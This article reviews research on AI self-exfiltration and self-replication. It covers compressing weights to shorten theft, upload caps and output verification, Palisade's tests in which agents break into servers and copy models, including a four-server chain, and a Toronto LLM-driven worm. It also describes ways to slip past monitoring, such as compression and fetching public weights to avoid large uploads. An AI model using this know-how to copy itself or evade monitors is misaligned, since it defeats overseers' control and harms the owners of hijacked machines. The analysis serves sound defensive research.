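It is less clear whether a persona stays the same when the underlying model changes. In *Persona self-replication experiment*, researchers took an "awakened" persona from Reddit and trained GPT-4o to support it. The persona then specified what a successor should learn, with help from Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers used the resulting 50 conversations to train a fresh GPT-4o and Meta's Llama-3.3-70B.

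The original persona then saw 50 pairs of answers and had to pick out its own. It was right 58% of the time against the new GPT-4o and 52% against Llama, neither distinguishable from guessing. But both successors had the persona's written instructions in their prompts. When the new GPT-4o lacked those instructions, the original identified its own answer 98% of the time. When an untrained GPT-4o had only the instructions, the original mistook that model's answer for its own in 78% of pairs. The test therefore shows mainly that the prompt carried the persona's style, and provides little evidence about whether any lasting aim moved with it.

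Ideas can even spread between agents that stay where they are. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) put one agent with an implanted ideology into a team of six working on software. It messaged the other agents, and some wrote the ideology into their memory files. A message promoting AI supremacy spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those on Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. A brief warning in the agents' instructions stopped nearly all such spread.

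## Compressing model weights to move them out of a datacentre

The size of a closed model's weights helps protect them from theft, because a transfer that takes months gives the developer time to spot it.

In their 2024 workshop paper *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?*, Brown and Mazeika studied how far compression weakens this defence, and they expanded the study with two co-authors in January 2026. The thief in their study is a person who has broken into the servers that run the model. AI companies also consider that the model might steal its own weights. Anthropic's risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, for example, includes "self-exfiltration and autonomous operation" among its risk pathways. The transfer calculations are the same whether the thief is a person or the model, but what happens after the file arrives differs.

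### A file that only has to survive the journey

A thief can make a stolen model much smaller than an ordinary four-bit version, because the file doesn't have to run as soon as someone loads it. It only has to preserve enough of the model for further training to restore the rest.

The researchers compressed the weights by clustering. A program splits the weights into short groups and builds a codebook, a limited set of typical groups. It then replaces each group with the number of the closest codebook entry. With groups of eight weights and 256 codebook entries, each group needs one 8-bit number, or 1 bit per weight. The codebook adds little to the total size because all the groups share it. Longer groups can bring the average below 1 bit per weight.

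The unpacked weights only roughly approximate the originals. If the original weights are normally distributed, compressing them to 1.15 bits per weight loses at least a fifth of their variance, even with the best possible method. The thief therefore trains the unpacked model on ordinary text to repair it. Some of the repaired model's ability comes from that text, so it didn't have to be copied out of the data centre.

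### How much ability survives

The researchers tested the method on two small open-weight models from Alibaba. The table gives scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and compares the method with AQLM, an established technique for quantizing to very few bits. Models with random weights scored about 26 to 27%.

| Model | Bits per weight | Size reduction | Clustering and repair | AQLM |
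|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | none | 56.5 | 56.5 |
| | 2.03 | 7.9 times | 55.5 | 50.7 |
| | 1.15 | 13.9 times | 54.9 | 23.5 |
| | 0.58 | 27.6 times | 48.4 | 24.1 |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | none | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| | 3.01 | 5.3 times | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| | 2.26 | 7.1 times | 61.2 | 60.3 |
| | about 1.5 | 10.7 times | 48.5 | 34.0 |

The best result is Qwen2-1.5B at 1.15 bits, which lost only 1.6 points on the exam after repair on a billion tokens. With AQLM, the same model scored at chance. But the exam understates the damage. On ordinary web text, the repaired model's loss was 3.69, up from 3.28, which is equivalent to an uncertainty of 40 equally likely next tokens instead of 27.

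The larger model did worse. At about 1.5 bits, the method beat AQLM by 14.5 points, but the compressed model had lost half of the original's margin over guessing. At 3 bits, the two methods were level. The researchers repaired this model on only 50 million tokens, about a ninetieth as many per parameter as they used for the smaller one, so longer training might have recovered more. An exam score is also weak evidence of how well a model handles long agent tasks.

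The study claims compression of 16 to 100 times "with minimal trade-offs", but the best-supported figure is about 14 times, from reducing 16-bit weights to 1.15 bits each. A sixteenfold reduction needs 1 bit per weight, and at the next level down in the table, 0.58 bits, performance fell by 8 points.

The claims of 100-fold or greater compression are based on how closely the unpacked weights match the originals, not on tests of what the models can do. For Meta's Llama 3 70B, the researchers report a close match at 0.1 bits per weight, a 160-fold reduction, but they lacked the resources for full evaluations. This result is hard to reconcile with theory, because if the weights were independent and normally distributed, compressing them to 0.1 bits each would leave a mean squared error of at least 87% of their variance. Either Llama's weights have far more regular structure than this calculation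 assumes, or the error looks small only because the weights are small numbers. Fourteenfold is the safer figure until someone repairs and tests a model compressed that far.

### From file size to days

The study turns file size into risk with a simple model:

days = size of the weights × fraction left after compression ÷ data that can leave per day

chance of success = (1 − p)^days

Here p is the chance that the defenders discover the transfer on any given day. Take a model with a trillion parameters, which occupies 2 TB (2,000 GB) at 16 bits. If 20 GB can leave each day and p is 1%, the results are:

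| Compression | Data to move | Days | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 GB | 100 | 37% |
| To a quarter | 500 GB | 25 | 78% |
| To a sixteenth | 125 GB | about 6 | 94% |

Most of the gain comes from the first step, ordinary 4-bit quantization, which needs no repair. Heavier compression matters more when less data can leave the datacentre each day. At 1 GB a day, the uncompressed transfer would take more than five years and almost certainly fail. The 4-bit transfer would succeed 0.7% of the time and the one-bit transfer 28%.

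The researchers use the example of a model with 1.8 trillion parameters, or 3.6 TB. They assume a daily detection chance of 0.1% and compression to a thirty-second of the original size. Under these assumptions, about 0.6 GB of weights could leave a text-only service each day, and compression would cut the transfer from 6,000 days to 188. A service that also sends images could leak about 31 GB a day, and compression would cut the transfer from 118 days to under four. But compressing the model this much leaves 0.5 bits per weight, slightly below the lowest level in the exam results.

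### A chance of detection that varies

The researchers acknowledge that they left out the effect of heavier activity on detection. With a fixed p, a thief who sends 20 GB a day is therefore no more likely to be caught on a given day than one who sends 20 MB, which can't be right. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) instead considers how long a leak takes. A very fast leak may finish before anyone can react. One that lasts days or weeks gives a response team time to step in, and one that takes months or years may deliver a model that is no longer worth having.

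If instead every gigabyte carries the same small chance of discovery, c, the chance of success is (1 − c) raised to the number of gigabytes sent. This doesn't depend on the daily rate, so sending the data slowly no longer helps the thief. Compression still helps as much as before.

The days aren't independent either. If the monitoring misses a transfer on the first day, it may be unable to detect that kind of transfer at all. If there is a 50% chance that it can't, and p is otherwise 2%, the average chance of detection on the first day is still 1%. But the uncompressed transfer now succeeds 57% of the time instead of 37%, so compression raises the chance of success by less.

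Compression can also expose the thief, because clustering uses computing time and storage on the developer's own servers. The study's model omits this risk. If q is the chance of discovery during compression, the chance of success becomes (1 − q) × (1 − p)^days. In the 20-GB-a-day example, compressing the weights to a sixteenth of their size instead of a quarter improves the chance of success only if it adds less than about 17% to the risk of discovery during compression. The exact percentages are unreliable because p is fixed, but under all of these assumptions a smaller file is easier to get out, unless the compression itself attracts attention.

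### Limits on outgoing data

Several defences depend on the size of the weights. Greenblatt (2024), in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, proposed capping the total data that leaves the servers, so that even someone who controlled all of them could not send out the weights. The cap has to leave room for the answers that customers pay for. For a hypothetical future model with 100 TB of weights, Greenblatt estimated that all its answers might compress to about 10 TB, even if it wrote a short book for everyone on Earth. The 100 TB figure already assumed some compression. Compressing the weights by a further factor of four would shrink them to 25 TB, which is 2.5 times the size of the answers instead of ten times.

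In May 2025 Anthropic introduced an early version of such limits. Its *Activating ASL-3 protections* explains that the limits make the size of the weights a security advantage, and that security systems can block traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests theft.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard meant to withstand the most capable state hackers. It keeps the weights in isolated enclaves and caps outgoing data in hardware, so the limit holds even if every attempt at detection fails. The draft states that this assumes the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave, and that a company needs other controls if it isn't. It also classes models that try to exfiltrate themselves as a form of insider threat, although this version has no measures specific to them.

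Aggressive compression means such a cap has to be tighter. At 2 GB a day, a 2 TB file would take 1,000 days to copy out, but a version fourteen times smaller would take about 72. The cap therefore has to be based on the smallest file from which someone could rebuild a useful model, rather than on the original file. A cap hardly helps with small models. A closed model with 27 billion parameters would take up 13.5 GB at 4 bits per parameter and could be copied out in a week under the same cap. Greenblatt later added a note calling the strategy somewhat less compelling because developers had begun to favour smaller models.

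Defenders can use compression too. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) used a small language model to predict the text of chatbot conversations, which let them compress the conversations to about 9% of their size without losing a word. A company that did this could lower its cap on outgoing data elevenfold, which would offset most of a fourteenfold reduction in the size of the weights. On competition mathematics, asking the model to rewrite its answers more briefly before compressing them brought the size below 4%. In the most extreme version, a smaller model outside the datacentre drafts an answer and asks the larger model yes-or-no questions about it, so only the replies are sent out. Ten replies closed 7 to 38% of the gap between the two models on harder tests, so customers would notice that the answers were worse than the larger model's.

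A company can also check the content of its outgoing answers. In the scheme that Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues tested, a separate server recomputes each answer and flags words that the model would not have produced. They estimate that this slows a thief by a factor of more than 200, so a 1-TB model that could have left in about a day would need over 200 days. Fourteenfold compression would cut that to about two weeks. The scheme detects tampering with the model's output, so it offers no protection against self-copying if the model itself generates answers that reveal its weights.

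These defences are still needed because the outer ones are too weak. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) describes security reviews that placed both companies at or just below level three on a five-level scale. On the five-level scale that the research organisation RAND developed for AI companies, level three means a company can stop criminal groups and insiders, but not leading state hackers.

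### Changing or marking the weights

The expanded study also tested three ways of protecting the weights themselves. The weakest was to make them harder to compress. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B further with a penalty that made its weights less alike, which made it 3 to 10% harder to compress. In the 20-GB-a-day example, that would add less than a day to a six-day transfer.

Another defence repeatedly changes the weights without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen at different times don't fit together. The researchers found that an attacker could undo this by converting the pieces to a common form. They restored one layer with a few dozen training steps, although restoring the whole model at once was much harder. Adding noise to the weights made the conversion less accurate but lowered MMLU performance by 6%, and they expected a skilled attacker to filter the noise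 out. This defence may slow an attacker down, but it can't be relied on alone.

The researchers preferred the third, a forensic watermark. The owner makes tiny changes to randomly chosen weights, and together these changes encode when and where that copy was in use. If the weights turn up elsewhere, the owner can read the watermark to identify the server they came from. Adding it took a tenth of a second on a data-centre GPU, and the researchers could still read it without errors after training the model on a further 1.2 million tokens.

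That test was far milder than the compression and retraining a stolen model might go through. The repair of Qwen2-1.5B used a billion tokens, about 800 times as many as the test, and came after compression that had already discarded much of the detail. The watermark might survive this because it is spread over many weights, but that has to be tested separately, as does deliberate removal, which the researchers did not attempt. A watermark also does not block copying. Investigators can check for it only once they have the stolen weights, and a covert replica has no reason to publish its own. It could help them trace a copy found on a seized machine, and it might deter a company or a criminal who fears being identified.

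### Who repairs the model

Repair took little computation in the tests because the models were small. At six operations per parameter per token, repairing Qwen2-1.5B on a billion tokens took about 9 × 10¹⁸ operations, or about six hours on one data-centre GPU. For a dense model with a trillion parameters, the same billion tokens would require about six months of computation on one GPU, but one GPU couldn't hold the model. Ordinary training needs around 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or 16 TB for this model, which would fill 200 GPUs with 80 GB each. If larger models also need proportionally more text, the computation grows to about 300 GPU-years. A mixture-of-experts model would need less computation but nearly as much memory.

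A government or a rich company could afford this training and still save most of the cost of developing a model. But a model moving itself couldn't repair its own file, because the file can't run on arrival. A person or another AI system would have to be waiting outside with the hardware, collect the pieces and run the training. The original could try to direct the work from inside the data centre, but its instructions would have to pass through the same monitored connection. Greenblatt thinks it would also be very hard for the model to distil itself unnoticed before leaving.

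Repair trains the model further on general text, so it could also weaken the behaviour or aims that the self-copying was meant to preserve.

A model acting alone would therefore do better with a file that works as soon as it arrives. That rules out the one-bit results and leaves ordinary quantization, at 4 bits or perhaps the 2.5 bits that Kim reached with a 27-billion-parameter model. At 2.5 bits, the 2-TB model would shrink to about 310 GB and take 16 days to transfer at 20 GB a day. If p is 1%, the chance of success would be 85%. The model would then need at least four data-centre GPUs with 80 GB each just to hold its weights.

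## The Palisade experiment: a 27-billion-parameter model copied between single-GPU servers

To copy itself, an open-weight model has to gain access to another machine and set itself up there. It doesn't have to get out of a guarded data centre, and its file works as soon as it arrives. Earlier replication tests gave models access to the other machine. In May 2026, Air and colleagues at the research group Palisade published what they believe is the first test in which a model had to break in before copying itself. One of the models that succeeded has 27 billion parameters and ran on a single GPU.

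### What the agents had to do

In most runs, the researchers set up two isolated containers on a GPU server, one for the agent and one for a deliberately vulnerable web server. They told the agent to take control of the web server and set up a working model there. They gave the agent the web server's address but didn't tell it what the vulnerability was, and nobody helped it after that.

The researchers tracked eight milestones. For the first four, the agent had to find the web application, obtain login details, log in and gain administrator rights. It then had to find the model's weights on its own machine, copy them to the target, start an inference program and get an answer from the replica. A run counted as a success only if the replica answered. The replica didn't have to attack anything itself, and the researchers tested that ability separately.

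The open-weight models, all from Alibaba's Qwen family, copied their own weights. The agent that broke in started a second agent to do the copying, because a single long session could have filled the model's context (the text it can process at once). Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models worked in a single session and installed Qwen3.5-122B instead of themselves, because their own weights are not publicly available (Min, 2026, *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines*). The Claude and GPT results therefore measure how well those models can break in and install a model, not whether they can copy themselves.

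Air and colleagues list 1,153 runs. The models refused to take part in 517 of them, and the published success rates exclude these runs, which is reasonable for measuring capability. If refusals counted as failures, the 27-billion-parameter model's success rate would fall from 33% to 27%, and the 122-billion-parameter model's from 19% to 7%. Refusals also depended on small details. The 122-billion-parameter model never refused in 114 runs at the second stage of a chain of copies but refused in 78% of runs at the third, which the researchers attribute to the name of one target appearing in the prompt.

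### How often they succeeded

For three of the milestones, the table shows how many runs reached each one. The last column gives a 95% confidence interval for each success rate, calculated from the counts.

| Model | Runs without refusal | Took control of target | Copied the weights | Replica answered | Compatible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 25 | 9 | 0 | 0 (0%) | 0–13% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 31 | 25 | 4 | 4 (13%) | 5–29% |
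| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 28 | 27 | 16 (33%) | 22–47% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 47 | 30 | 9 | 9 (19%) | 10–33% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 36 | 8 | 2 (6%) | 2–18% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 37 | 32 | 6 (16%) | 8–31% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 29 (81%) | 65–90% |
| GPT-5 | 47 | 45 | 20 | 0 (0%) | 0–8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 85 | 77 | 22 | 0 (0%) | 0–4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36 | 34 | 29 | 12 (33%) | 20–50% |

Qwen3.6-27B did better at replicating than Qwen3.5-122B, but their ranges overlap, and a gap this large could easily be due to chance. Still, the smaller model was not clearly worse, despite having less than a quarter of the parameters.

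The closed models improved mostly at the steps after the break-in. All six took control of the target in at least 90% of runs. Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, usually failed to copy the weights after that, whereas Opus 4.6, released nine months later, copied them every time it had control. GPT-5 copied the weights in 20 runs but never got the model to start. All the agents were moving the same file of about 119 GB, so the difference came from their skill. The file only had to move between two containers on one server, though, which is much easier than sending it across the internet.

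According to Air and colleagues, late failures usually happened because the context filled up or a transfer timed out. Qwen3.6-27B copied its weights in all 27 runs in which it located them, while Qwen3.6-35B did so in only four of seven. File size may have contributed to this difference, since a smaller file should make time-outs less likely, but it can't account for all of it, because the 35B model's file would be only about 30% larger at the same precision.

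### Better models of the same size

Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3.6-35B are successive generations with the same number of parameters, and both ran on a single Nvidia A100 with 80 GB of memory. The older model produced no replicas in 25 runs, and the newer one produced four in 31. That difference could be luck, since two equally capable models would differ this much about one time in eight. But the share of runs in which the model reached the earlier milestone of taking control of the target rose from 36% to 81%, far too large a change to put down to chance.

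The same hardware that could host only a model incapable of replicating can therefore host a capable one a generation later. Training improvements, as well as compression, reduce the footprint needed for replication.

Qwen3.6-27B probably also owes much of its success to being from a newer generation. According to Alibaba Cloud, it beats Qwen3.5-397B, a model with nearly 15 times as many parameters, on all the major coding benchmarks. It also differs in architecture from Qwen3.5-122B, a mixture of experts that uses only 10 billion parameters for each token. Qwen3.6-27B is dense and uses all its parameters, so it does almost three times as much calculation per token, though it needs far less memory. The two models also ran in different harnesses, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of size.

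Air and colleagues write that Qwen3.6-27B "already matches" GPT-5.4, since both succeeded in 33% of runs. The comparison is loose because GPT-5.4 had to install a model more than four times as large and do it in one session.

Zhou and Freeman at Anthropic reported in October 2026 that models with up to 30 billion parameters could complete many of the steps of replication but made mistakes when combining them. In Palisade's experiment, Qwen3.6-27B combined the steps successfully in a third of its runs. The findings don't necessarily conflict, because Palisade's targets were servers with suitable GPUs and a single, easily exploited flaw, while Zhou and Freeman were studying much weaker devices.

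### The precision of the copies

Quantization made the result for Qwen3.5-122B possible, because the model's 16-bit weights would not have fit on the two Nvidia H100s that ran it. The file the agents transferred averages just under 8 bits per parameter, so the researchers almost certainly used an 8-bit version. A public 8-bit version exists, and Nvidia's deployment guide, *Qwen3.5-122B-A10B*, uses it.

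vLLM's *Qwen3.5 122B A10B*, another set-up guide, recommends eight H100s at 16 bits, four at 8 bits and a single 80-GB GPU at 4 bits. Palisade got by with half the recommended number at 8 bits, perhaps because a lone agent needs less spare memory than a service with many users. The post *Qwen3.5-122B-A10B NVFP4 Quantized for DGX Spark* on NVIDIA's developer forum describes a 4-bit version that shrinks the files from 234 GB to 75 GB. A replicating model of this size could therefore fit on one data-centre GPU instead of two, if it still worked well enough at 4 bits.

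Quantization could shrink the smaller models too, since Qwen3.6-27B fits on an A100 without it. vLLM's *Qwen3.5 35B A3B* says the older 35-billion-parameter model fits on a single 24-GB GPU at 4 bits, and its successor has the same number of parameters.

Air and colleagues conclude that self-replication is within reach of consumer hardware, because both of the smaller models that succeeded have fewer than 40 billion parameters, which Epoch AI treats as the limit for a top gaming card. They did not test this. An RTX 5090 has 32 GB of memory, so the 27-billion-parameter model would have to run at 8 bits or fewer, and 8 bits would leave little room for context. Their conclusion is still plausible. When Jang and colleagues tested the same model as a customer-service agent, it called unavailable tools no more often at 4 bits than at 16. But breaking into a server and installing a model is a different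 task, and Palisade did not measure how much running the model at 4 bits would lower its success rate.

### Four servers in 2 hours 41 minutes

To test whether replicas could copy themselves again, the researchers rented four servers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, each with one 80-GB GPU. They started Qwen3.6-27B on the Canadian server with a single prompt. It took control of the American server, copied its weights, harness and prompt there, and launched the replica. That replica did the same to the Finnish server, and the replica in Finland did the same to the Indian server. Each of the three target servers had a different security flaw.

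The whole chain took 2 hours 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes per copy. The researchers stopped it while the last replica was still working. Unlike the runs in containers, this one sent the weights between real machines in different countries. At the rental prices Air and colleagues give, the four servers would have cost roughly $15 to $27 for the whole run.

This was one completed chain, so it shows that such a chain is possible but not how often it would work. If each copy succeeded a third of the time, only about one chain in 27 would get through three targets without a failed attempt. The replicas also didn't have to search for targets, because the researchers had set up each server so that the address in the prompt led to the next one.

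In containers, Qwen3.5-122B's success rate fell along the chain, from 19% against the first target to 9% (10 of 114) against the second and 6% (6 of 94) against the third. Each stage involved a different flaw, so the fall may reflect harder targets rather than weaker replicas.

Palisade also released a simulator that extrapolates from the measured times and success rates. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports a scenario in which Claude Opus produces 13,000 replicas in 12 hours, assuming an unlimited supply of targets. A simple growth formula gives about the same number:

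copies after n rounds = (1 + s)ⁿ

If every copy makes one attempt per 45-minute round and succeeds 81% of the time, 16 rounds produce about 13,000 copies. At Qwen3.6-27B's success rate of one in three, the same 16 rounds produce about 100 copies, and at Qwen3.5-122B's rate of 19%, they produce about 16.

The figure for Opus also assumes that its copies would attack at the same 81% success rate, which the experiment did not show. Opus installed copies of Qwen3.5-122B, which would go on to attack at Qwen's lower rate. To keep up the faster pace, Opus would need its own weights, which Anthropic keeps secret. Palisade calls the simulation an upper limit because the test machines were poorly defended and a real agent would have to find its own targets.

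### Weights that anyone can download

In most successful runs, the agent copied the weights directly from its own machine. In some, it downloaded them to the target from Hugging Face, a public website for sharing AI models. The researchers had not suggested this. They saw it most often with Opus 4.6, which had worked out that the model it was installing was available there.

When an agent downloads public weights to a new machine, the original machine sends only the harness, the prompt and some commands, so the large upload that upload limits and traffic monitoring are meant to catch never takes place.

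The new machine still receives a large file, and running the model puts a heavy load on its GPU. Air and colleagues list both as possible warning signs, along with new inference programs and network scanning. They point out that servers with suitable GPUs often download and run models for legitimate reasons. The same activity would be much more conspicuous on a machine that normally does neither.

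A copying process that relies on downloads is vulnerable because it depends on the website hosting the model. Hugging Face could withdraw a model or block requests from machines known to be infected. Replicas already running would not be affected, since each holds a full set of weights that it can pass on directly. Popular models are also available in more than one place. For example, Alibaba Cloud offers Qwen3.6-27B on both Hugging Face and ModelScope.

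### Are the models too bulky to spread?

Security experts who spoke to Live Science doubted that self-copying models were an immediate threat, mainly because the models are so large. Moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored company network would probably create a lot of suspicious traffic. Jeff Watkins, of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, said it was not currently feasible for something as powerful as Anthropic's Claude Mythos to copy itself because doing so would take too many resources.

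Watkins is probably right about frontier models. A model with 5 trillion parameters at 16 bits would take about 22 hours to transfer over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, and the copy would then need a large cluster of GPUs. The objection is much weaker for Qwen3.6-27B, which would take about seven minutes at 16 bits and two minutes at 4 bits over the same connection. A company watching its network closely might still notice a 13.5 GB 4-bit copy going to an unfamiliar machine, but that is about a ninth of the data that had to be transferred for Qwen3.5-122B.

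Loading the weights can take longer than moving them. NVIDIA warns that starting Qwen3.5-122B for the first time takes 30 to 45 minutes on its recommended set-up, and the weights alone took 28.5 minutes to load in one measured start. Air and colleagues put a whole replication at 30 to 60 minutes. Smaller files should also shorten loading, though loading time depends on the machine's storage as well.

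For a model of this size, finding a suitable host is probably harder than moving the file. Air and colleagues consider this the main bottleneck, because few servers on the internet have a suitable GPU, and an agent would have to find one that it could also break into. The experiment skipped that search. It also made the break-in easier than usual, since each target had a single simple flaw, no intrusion detection, and login details stored where real web applications rarely keep them. The researchers did not try harnesses designed for the task or extra training, either of which might have improved the models' performance.

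Nobody was defending the targets, so the success rates measure how often the model copied itself but not whether it could do so undetected. Air and colleagues argue that copies could multiply faster than defenders respond, citing a median of 10 days for organizations to detect an intruder. That figure covers many kinds of intrusion, including ones that leave a machine working normally. A model that occupies most of an expensive GPU leaves little of it for the owner's work, and the owner may notice within hours.

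## The Toronto experiment: a worm that runs its model on the machines it infects

In Palisade's experiment, every copy needed a server with a large GPU, and few machines on the internet have one. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), published a month later by a team led from the University of Toronto, reports a test of a worm that needs far fewer of these servers. A few infected machines run the language model, and the others send it requests.

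### Fixed and generated attacks

An ordinary worm carries only the attacks its author chose in advance. WannaCry infected more than 300,000 machines in 2017, according to The Star's *Scientists find way to supercharge dangerous computer ‘worms’ with AI* (2026). It relied on a Windows flaw for which a patch had existed for months, and installing the patch blocked that attack.

The Toronto worm uses a language model to examine each machine, guess its weaknesses and write an attack that targets them. If the attack fails, the model tries something else. Fixing one flaw protects a machine only if the model can't find another. The worm can also use security advisories published after the model was trained. It gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts on three machines with flaws disclosed in 2026, which the model could not have learned about in training.

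Much of the worm's ability comes from its harness. Guan and colleagues argue that small models reason well enough for the job but lack knowledge, so the harness looks up technical information for the model when needed. It also splits the work into stages, stores notes and provides ready-made tools for installing a copy. Reference material doesn't have to fit in the GPU's memory, so a good harness lets a worm use a smaller model.

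### Fifteen runs on 33 machines

The researchers built an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, including Linux servers, Windows machines and simulated devices such as a printer and a camera. They ran the worm 15 times for seven days each. Every run began on one infected machine, and the worm had no map of the network and no human help.

| Result | Average per run | Share of the 33 machines |
|---|---|---|
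| Flaws correctly identified | 31.3 | 95% |
| Machines under full control | 23.1 | 70% |
| Machines running a copy of the worm | 20.4 | 62% |

The copies reached up to seven generations, with an average of 5.1. Guan and colleagues also write that the worm took control of 73.8% of the network, but that figure is 23.1 machines divided by 31.3, the number of flaws found. The worm took control of 70% of the 33 machines.

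Single attempts usually failed. The paper's results for each machine add up to 337 successes in 996 attempts, or about one in three. Clark, in *Import AI 467*, multiplies the success rates of the separate stages and estimates that about 37% of attempts end in a working copy. That estimate gives every machine equal weight. Weighting by attempts instead gives about 30%. The worm made up for failed attempts by trying again, and on one machine it succeeded once in 54 attempts.

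### Which machines run the model

Guan and colleagues do not name the model or give its size or precision. They describe it as an open-weight model from 2025, quantized to fit on one GPU with 80 GB of memory. They did not alter it themselves, so they probably downloaded it already quantized.

The reported hardware figures allow a rough estimate of the model's size. The number of requests a GPU could handle at once depended on the memory left after loading the model, and was about three for an 80-GB GPU and six for a 96-GB GPU. The extra 16 GB therefore made room for about three more requests. The three requests on the smaller GPU would also need about 16 GB, leaving about 64 GB for the weights. Since the request counts are rounded, the weights could plausibly take up anywhere from 50 to 70 GB. That would mean 100 to 140 billion parameters at 4 bits each, or half as many at 8 bits.

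Five of the 33 machines counted as having a GPU that could run this model. The worm is designed to install the model on any of these machines it infects and use it to answer requests from other infected machines. A machine without a suitable GPU, such as the printer, runs only the harness, which sends the model a description of the situation, gets back the next step and carries it out. If one GPU machine goes down, the requests go to another.

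In the main runs, which produced the averages above, the worm never ran its model on an infected machine. To run all 15 networks in parallel, the researchers left the GPUs out of the five machines and served every request from a shared pool of 30 GPUs outside the networks, or two per run. Requests travelled back along the chain of copies to the first machine, which passed them to the pool. Shutting down that machine would have cut every copy off from the model, so these runs don't support the paper's claim that the worm has no single point of failure.

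In a separate test, the researchers examined whether the worm could install its model on the same five machines with real GPUs. They gave it administrator access, so it did not have to break in. It set up a copy with its own working model in 22 of 32 attempts (68.8%), compared with 30 of 32 for a copy that only had to borrow one. Only those 22 count as replicas in this report, because they had their own weights. The 20.4 copies per run in the main experiment were copies of the harness.

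Combining the two results gives a rough estimate of how many machines would run the model. The worm took control of about four of the five GPU machines in a typical run. If it had installed the model on 69% of them, two or three would have been running it by the end of the week. That is close to the two GPUs the worm had in each run, but it had those from the first minute. Guan and colleagues assume that it had already captured GPUs elsewhere, and they acknowledge that it may have spread faster than it would have from a single GPU.

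### What a smaller model would change

With a smaller model, more machines could do the job of the five. If a share f of machines can run the model, the chance that a worm finds at least one among k infected machines is

chance = 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

In the Toronto network, the share of suitable machines, f, was 15%, so ten infected machines would include at least one suitable machine about 80% of the time. The chance would be about 10% if f were 1%, and nearly 100% if f were 50%. Guan and colleagues estimate that Nvidia shipped 15 to 20 million data-centre GPUs over four years, most of them with at least 80 GB of memory. But a large share of those are probably in big data centres, and an ordinary office network may have none. A 27-billion-parameter model at 4 bits would also fit on many gaming cards.

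Each GPU could also serve more copies. If the weights take up 64 GB of an 80-GB GPU, 16 GB remains for requests. Halving the weights' size would leave 48 GB, enough for three times as many requests of the same size.

The pace of spread might change most with a smaller model. In the Toronto experiment, the number of infected machines at first grew steadily, by about three a day, and then growth slowed. In Palisade's simulator, by contrast, every copy speeds up the next round. One likely reason is that each new copy in Toronto added another attacker but no computing power. An infected machine that can run the model adds both, so a model small enough to run on most machines could make the spread accelerate until targets ran short.

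A smaller model might also be worse at the task. Two-thirds of failed break-ins came from badly formed code, which Guan and colleagues attribute to the limits of a relatively small model. Shrinking the model further would probably produce more of these errors unless the technology improves.

Goldman (2026), in *A new AI-powered computer worm*, reports security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly's warning that defenders will find it harder to spot model files moving across a network as models shrink. Infected machines that don't run the model themselves never receive such a file, but they have to stay in contact with a machine that does.

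### The argument that infections are free

Guan and colleagues argue that stolen computing power changes the economics of attacks. Skilled people could always tailor an attack to a particular target, but each target took time and money. Ordinary worms could infect many machines cheaply, but only machines with the specific flaw they exploited. The Toronto worm tailors each attack without human work and runs on its victims' hardware, so each further infection costs the attacker nothing.

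Using stolen GPUs saves a modest amount of rent. At the prices in Palisade's study, about $1.40 to $2.50 per GPU-hour, renting two GPUs for a week (336 GPU-hours) would have cost $470 to $840, or $23 to $41 per infected machine. That saving matters to someone who wants to infect a million home computers, but hardly to someone attacking a bank. For the bank attacker, the main advantage of stolen hardware is probably that no one can trace or close a rental account.

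The argument also leaves out several costs:

- **Time.** Each target took hundreds of requests to the model, and the worm needed about five days to reach half the network. Guan and colleagues accept that this gives defenders longer to respond than a conventional worm would, though they expect faster hardware and more efficient models to shorten it.
- **Lost machines.** No owner cleaned up an infected machine during the main runs. If a worm makes three new copies a day and each survives two days on average, it levels off at about six copies. Losing a GPU machine costs it more than losing a printer, because other copies may depend on it.
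- **Other uses.** Criminals already use hijacked computers to mine cryptocurrency. A GPU that runs the worm's model can't earn money that way at the same time.
- **Attention.** More infections bring more investigators.

*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) gives an example of the risk of prosecution. The Conficker worm of 2008 spread so widely that the criminals behind it found it too risky to use. The report excludes worms that rewrite themselves after release, but people who release those also risk prosecution.

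This risk deters some people much more than others. Halstead and Righetti put the chance that at least one amateur hacker would release a data-destroying worm in a given year, if able to, at 99%. They put it at 4% for experienced teams of about ten, although the median expert in their small survey said 60%. Each additional infection therefore costs little money but still carries a risk for an attacker who has something to lose.

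### No AI company to refuse service

The company that runs a closed model can refuse an attacker's requests, limit their number or close the account. These controls do not affect a worm that runs an open-weight model on captured machines. Training the model to refuse is not a dependable barrier either, because whoever controls the machine can change the prompts and software around the model. Guan and colleagues conclude that even perfect safeguards at AI companies would not stop such a worm.

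That conclusion holds once a model's weights are public, but the developer has control until it publishes them. Even after publication, a cloud provider can disconnect an infected GPU server that it owns. The Hacker News (2026) concludes that containment has to happen on the network and on the machines themselves, and advises companies to separate their GPU servers from the rest of their systems. This would help most against a worm that can run its model on only a few machines. If an ordinary desktop computer could run the model, isolating the GPU servers would no longer be enough.

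### No defences and no attempt to hide

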